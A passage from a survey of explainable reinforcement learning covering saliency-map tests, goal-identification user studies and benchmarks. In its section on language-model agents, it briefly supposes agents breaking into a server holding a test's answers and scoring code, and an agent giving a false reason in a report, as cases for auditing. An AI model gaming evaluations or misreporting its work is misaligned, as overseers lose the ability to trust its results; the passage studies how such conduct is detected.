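The paper proposes letting the user define the behaviour as a number that can be calculated for any policy. Here it could be the average probability, across a fixed set of requests, of choosing that song. If this number changes smoothly with the network's weights, existing methods could be applied to it. For example, TracIn could be used to find the training records that did most to raise it. The paper defines the problem and describes how to adapt three methods, but doesn't implement the adaptations.

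Teams of agents pose a different problem because each agent may record only its own part of the work. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) combines these records into a diagram of tasks, with an arrow between two tasks when the records show which came first. The method uses diagrams from several runs to answer questions in words, and marks what it can't determine. For example, if the records show that task A came before task C but not when task B happened, the answer is that agents must complete A, and *may* need to complete B, before C. In two user studies, the diagrams and answers significantly improved people's ability to answer questions about the team.

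### Agents built on language models

Language models can also act as agents. A program gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a command line, then passes the result of each tool call back to the model until the task is finished. The state includes all the text so far, and an action is a message or a tool call.

Many of the methods above are hard to apply to these agents. A language model doesn't normally estimate a Q for each action, and it has too many possible outputs to list them all and compare the best with the worst. When a network has no Q, Bastani and colleagues use an action's log probability instead, but a sentence can be improbable just because of its wording.

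On the other hand, these agents leave records that a Pong player doesn't. When an agent writes a plan before acting, a reader can see where it later departed from that plan. A tool log records the agent's actions and their results. Reasoning text may give a reason for each step, though it can leave out the real cause.

Suppose the bank uses an agent to check applicant A's job, and the agent reports that the employer couldn't confirm it. If the log contains no attempt to contact the employer, the stated reason is false. If the log contains a call and an unhelpful reply, the reason could be true, but the log doesn't show whether the reply affected the agent's recommendation. To find out, the bank could restart the agent from that step with a reply that confirms the job, and repeat this several times because the model's output varies. This works only if the bank can restore everything else to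 how it was, which it can't do if, for example, the agent has already emailed the employer.

The records also don't show why the agent chose one plan over another, or what in its training made it likely to do so. In a long task, something the agent read at step 3 can influence what it does at step 300 without appearing in the plan, the log or the reasoning in between.

Investigators may also have to infer what a group of agents was trying to do. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests the hacking skills of several agents, and the agents break into the server that holds the test's answers and scoring code. The logs show which files they opened, and some of their messages to one another mention the scoring. The agents may have wanted to steal the answers, or to understand how the scoring worked.

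A motive in this sense is the goal that best accounts for a series of actions. An agent that wanted the answers should look for them and submit them, while one that wanted to understand the scoring should look for the scoring code. But the same break-in could serve both goals. The agents' messages are not independent evidence, because an agent could repeat a reason it had read in another agent's message. The developer could test the motive more directly by running the exercise again and giving some agents the scoring code at the start. If those agents broke in much less often than the others, that would suggest the original group mainly wanted to understand the scoring.

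## Testing explanations of agents

Many tests of explanations for classifiers depend on knowing the right output. For example, a researcher who knows which bird is in each photograph can check whether an explanation helps people notice the classifier's mistakes. But the right move for an agent is seldom known. Stepping away from a reward may be a mistake or the start of a better route, and it may take hundreds of steps to find out which.

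Researchers often test whether people can predict the agent's next action, as Madumal and colleagues did with their strategy game. But a single move can serve several aims. An agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* might turn right to eat dots, chase a ghost or escape from one, and someone who predicts the turn correctly may not know why the agent made it. Explanations of an agent's aims are also rare. In the surveys that Rachum and colleagues pooled, only three papers were about what an agent was optimising for.

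### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A well-known tactic is to open a tunnel in the wall and send the ball through it to reach the top rows. A saliency map of a trained agent can be bright around the tunnel, but this does not by itself show that the agent has learned to aim there.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested conclusions of this kind, and knew of no earlier work that had evaluated saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents. They first reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 relied on reading the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also included a proposal about what it had learned. Only three claims had further experimental support. One research team had collected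 more saliency maps from repeated games, and the other two claims were tested by altering the image, such as by adding an object. Some claims may have been impossible to test. For example, it is hard to think of an experiment that could disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting each claim into what is bright on the saliency map, what the agent has learned, and what it does as a result. One such claim about *Breakout* is that the bricks are bright, the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

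To test this, the team had to change the game itself, because most saliency methods blur or cover pixels, which produces pictures the game would never show. They used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that let researchers move objects and then draw a normal picture of the new situation.

If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel should stay about equally bright on the heat map wherever it is. To test this, the team slid the whole wall sideways. The tunnel became less bright when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The brightness therefore depended heavily on location, which is strong evidence that the agent has no general concept of a tunnel. The team did not compare where the agent sent the ball, so it may still have aimed at some tunnels,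 but the heat map was poor evidence that it did.

They also studied *Amidar*, in which the player travels along a network of paths and avoids enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's character. They froze the displayed score, reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, so the display did influence its play. But the score's brightness in the maps stayed close to the original pattern. Someone looking at the maps could not have told a successful game from one in which the agent was about to die.

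A third claim came from watching the maps, where enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness was weak, and it was positive for some enemies and negative for others. When the team moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation was almost zero (between −0.06 and 0.04).

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting ideas about an agent but can't confirm them. They tested three kinds of map on two games, with one training algorithm. Their method also needs a game that researchers can edit, and it would not work well for repeated changes to an agent with memory. Still, it can detect an error that randomising the network's weights would miss, in which a map correctly shows which pixels affect the output but people interpret it wrongly.

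### Measuring what people can do with an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what an explanation enables people to do, and not only what people think of it. They illustrate this with a small game in which the agent controls a soldier, who shares a map with a villager and some skeletons. Suppose the soldier moves north to protect the villager:

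| Measure | Question in this game | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Where will the soldier move next? | Can be easy to guess, and matters little in a task of hundreds of steps |
| Sub-goal | What is the soldier doing over the next few moves, such as crossing the nearest bridge? | Nobody has an objective way to establish the true sub-goal |
| Goal | Is the soldier there to protect the villager or to kill skeletons? | Needs a separate trained agent for each possible goal |
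| State change | What would make the soldier act differently, such as the villager standing three tiles nearer? | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
| Team performance | How well do the soldier and a person playing the villager do together? | A team can do well without any explanation |

Some tests also can't fairly evaluate the explanations they seem to suit best, because those explanations may contain the answer. A person could answer the state-change question by copying from a counterfactual explanation, or a next-action question by copying from an explanation that names the next action. Sub-goal tests avoid this problem, but researchers have to label the sub-goals by hand.

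Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting how often teammates get in each other's way, which is hard, and timing people's answers, which is easy but gives very noisy data. They recommend a control group without explanations, to show whether people are guessing or are biased towards certain answers. In some studies, a plain statement of the agent's next action could serve as the control.

### Guessing what Ms. Pac-Man is trying to do

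Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, carried out the goal test. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with its own reward:

- 1 for each dot eaten;
- 1 for each energy pill or ghost eaten;
- 0.5 for each step survived;
- −0.5 for each step survived, so that the agent tried to lose a life quickly.

They then showed 100 people, recruited online, a position in the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

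| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

One goal raised the average accuracy for reward forecasts considerably. Only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify its goal. Even so, people identified that goal only 50.5% of the time, and they averaged about 30% on the other three.

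The next-action descriptions also did well on one goal, survival, which people identified correctly 46.5% of the time. Bias in people's guesses probably explains part of this. They answered "survive" to 36% of all the next-action questions, so they would have been right on about 36% of the survival questions even if the descriptions had been uninformative. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to stay alive or eat dots.

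Saliency maps seem to have misled people in consistent ways. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. For example, when the agent's goal was to lose a life, people most often thought its goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map only works if the network relies on the same objects that the person thinks matter for a goal.

The videos were the only explanations that beat chance on all four goals, with accuracy from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. They also explain the least, because a video only shows what the agent did next in a similar position, and the viewer has to work out why. The study had no group that just watched the finished agent play, so it can't show whether choosing a similar moment from training helped.

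People's opinions of the explanations poorly predicted how accurately they identified goals. They rated reward forecasts lowest for confidence, ease and understanding, although forecasts came second for accuracy. They thought they understood the next-action descriptions almost as well as the videos, but identified far fewer goals with the descriptions. They were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers about next-action descriptions, but only 28% of those confident answers were correct. With videos, greater confidence generally went with greater accuracy.

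Several participants in the study found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Four questions per method is very few for judging any one person. The agents also made some moves that didn't suit their own goals, which would make those goals harder to identify from any accurate explanation.

Two earlier studies also used agents with different rewards. Septon and colleagues, who combined policy summaries with reward decomposition, had people choose the better of two agents. Huber and colleagues asked people which sources of reward, such as dots or ghosts, mattered most to an agent. According to Towers and colleagues, people in both studies did badly but felt confident.

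These findings are compatible with the better results from Madumal and colleagues' study, in which causal explanations helped people predict an agent's next action. The two studies tested different abilities, and an explanation could easily improve one without improving the other.

### Positive results that rest on ratings

Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study. Many such studies rely on ratings. In the evaluation of CausalXRL, Zhang and colleagues showed causal graphs of a strategy game to eight experienced players. Their average ratings for explanation quality and trust were mostly above 4 out of 5. These ratings show that the players liked the graphs, but not that they had understood the agent correctly. One player thought that two opposing arrows were a contradiction until the experimenter explained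 them.

Zhang and colleagues also included a small prediction test. Players gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the causal graphs, and 4 out of 8 with SHAP values and a view of earlier positions. The test is more informative than the ratings, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the answers were independent. The team describes the study as exploratory.

Boggess and colleagues measured both performance and opinion for their diagrams of how a team of agents works. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new diagrams, compared with 3.1 using a separate flowchart for each agent. The researchers told participants how well they had done before asking for ratings, yet the new diagrams scored significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. A study based only on ratings would have missed most of the benefit. In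 a second study, with 21 people, written answers about the team improved both accuracy and all seven ratings. So ratings do sometimes agree with performance, but researchers can't know this without measuring performance too. (The comparison also favoured the new methods, because many of the questions were about coordination, which separate charts don't show.)

*ReShap* (2026), which presents a method for making policies readable, has a study design that measures both understanding and trust. To test understanding, participants work out the agent's action from the readable policy. They then watch clips of the readable policy and the original and rate how much they trust each one. Similar ratings would show that the two policies look equally trustworthy, but not that either deserves the trust.

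Gyevnar and Towers point out that ratings can still help predict whether people will adopt an explanation. Researchers can also compare ratings with performance to find explanations that make people confidently wrong.

### Automatic benchmarks

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven attribution methods without human participants. The benchmark has six games, including *Breakout*, *Pong* and a commercial basketball game. Two of its tests replace important or unimportant features with zeros and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. Two more, the prediction gaps from OpenXAI, add noise to the features instead, and a fifth measures stability.

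The ranking of explanation methods depends on the test. Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the agent's actions and explains the trees. On Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it ranked first on both tests that replace inputs with zeros, but sixth and fifth of seven on the tests that add noise. The team attributes the low ranks to imprecision in the noise tests, but the zero tests are questionable too. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright, so replacing the angle with zero gives the agent a favorable reading instead of removing the information.

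Xiong and colleagues also give an example from practice. Fighting bots in one of the company's games kept attacking twice before a special move, when an expert would attack once. TabularSHAP indicated that the bot had not used the move because the game listed it as unavailable. The developers traced this to a programming error, and after they fixed it the bots learned the expert sequence. Fixing a real fault is better evidence than a high rating, though this is only one case and the method's developers chose it.

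XRL-Bench covers only the features behind single actions. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations written in words. The researchers trained three agents to play *Crafter*, a survival game, with rewards that led one to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and writes five predictions from it, each about what the agent would do if the situation changed in a certain way. They then make each change and run the agent. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that come true. This is the simulatability test from earlier sections, with a language model in place of the person.

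Kim and colleagues used the benchmark to test their own system, FAX. It drafts an explanation, splits it into claims and checks doubtful ones by running the agent on altered situations. For example, to check the claim that the agent made a pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron and test whether the agent still makes one. FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best existing approach. When it reconsidered its draft without running these checks, it scored 0.18. Every system that used a language model scored at least 0.95 for fluency, including one that scored 0.14 for faithfulness.

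The agents' unusual goals matter because a language model can often guess what a typical model would do. On three standard medical, credit and criminal justice datasets, a language model with no access to the model it was explaining scored 0.74, slightly better than FAX at 0.70. Chance was 0.5. Kim and colleagues then retrained the criminal justice model without its most important feature, the number of prior crimes. The language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54, apparently because its explanations had been based on what usually predicts reoffending.

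FAX's lead on *Crafter* calls for some caution. The system improves its explanations by editing situations and running the agent, which is also how the benchmark scores them. The predictions depend on the explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes a whole strategy. The same language model wrote both the explanations and the predictions, and no people took part. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they need a human study to confirm the gains.

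More than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's explanations were still wrong. Each prediction also concerned a single action, even when the original question was about the agent's future plans. An explanation could therefore score well on this benchmark and still leave a person unable to tell the diamond seeker from the hoarder.
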